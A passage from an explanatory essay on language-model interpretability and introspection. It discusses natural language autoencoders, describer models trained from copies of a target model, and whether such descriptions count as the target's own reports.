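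Natural language autoencoders, a newer method, have done better on a similar problem. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about a fictional Oxford study, and its describer sometimes named that study, although the text used to train the describer did not mention it. The describer had started as a copy of that model, though, so its weights already contained the story. Something in the activation probably prompted it to mention the study, but the details could have come from either model.

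Starting from a copy of the target model seems to help a model predict the target's behaviour. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict how a target's output would change if researchers replaced one of its activations or removed a hint from a question. With Qwen3-8B as the target, a trained copy of Qwen3-8B was exactly right on 64.0% of the questions about activations and 83.4% of those about hints. Llama-3.1-8B, trained the same way, scored 54.1% and 58.1%. Without training, Qwen3-8B scored 5.0% and 8.9%.

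They call this advantage privileged access, a term philosophers use for the special way people know their own minds. But in a related task, describing what directions in Llama-3.1-8B respond to, the older Llama-3-8B did about as well as a copy of Llama-3.1-8B. Success seems to depend on the two models having similar activations rather than on their being the same model. By contrast, a person usually knows their own thoughts better than a close relative does.

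### Whether the description is the first model's report

Text from a separate describer is not a report by the target network, even if it is accurate, because a report has to be the network's own statement. Similarly, a doctor may learn something from a patient's brain scan that the patient can't say, but the patient has not reported it. The describer is closer to a probe that produces sentences, and its success is evidence of what the activations contain.

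Even a describer that starts as a copy of the target becomes a different model through training. Li, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not self-explanation in the strictest sense, because the target stays fixed while only the explainer changes. If engineers replaced the original with the trained copy, the copy could report on its own states, but this would not show whether the original could do the same.

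Smaller changes fall between these cases. The document in *Latent Introspection* changed no weights, so any report it drew out came from the original model. The trained vector in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* is a borderline case because it is a permanent addition to the network, but it helped even when the injection came in layers after the one where the vector acts. This suggests that it mainly strengthened existing processes. Training a whole model on thousands of descriptions gives it far more opportunity to learn something new.

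Researchers could also use the recognition test on the describers by having one describe the activation for the first chip, giving that description to the original model in a new conversation, and asking which of two close reds it fits. If the model chose correctly, the description would have preserved the shade and the model would have understood the description. But the model would know the shade only from the description, and would not have recognised it as the one it saw before.
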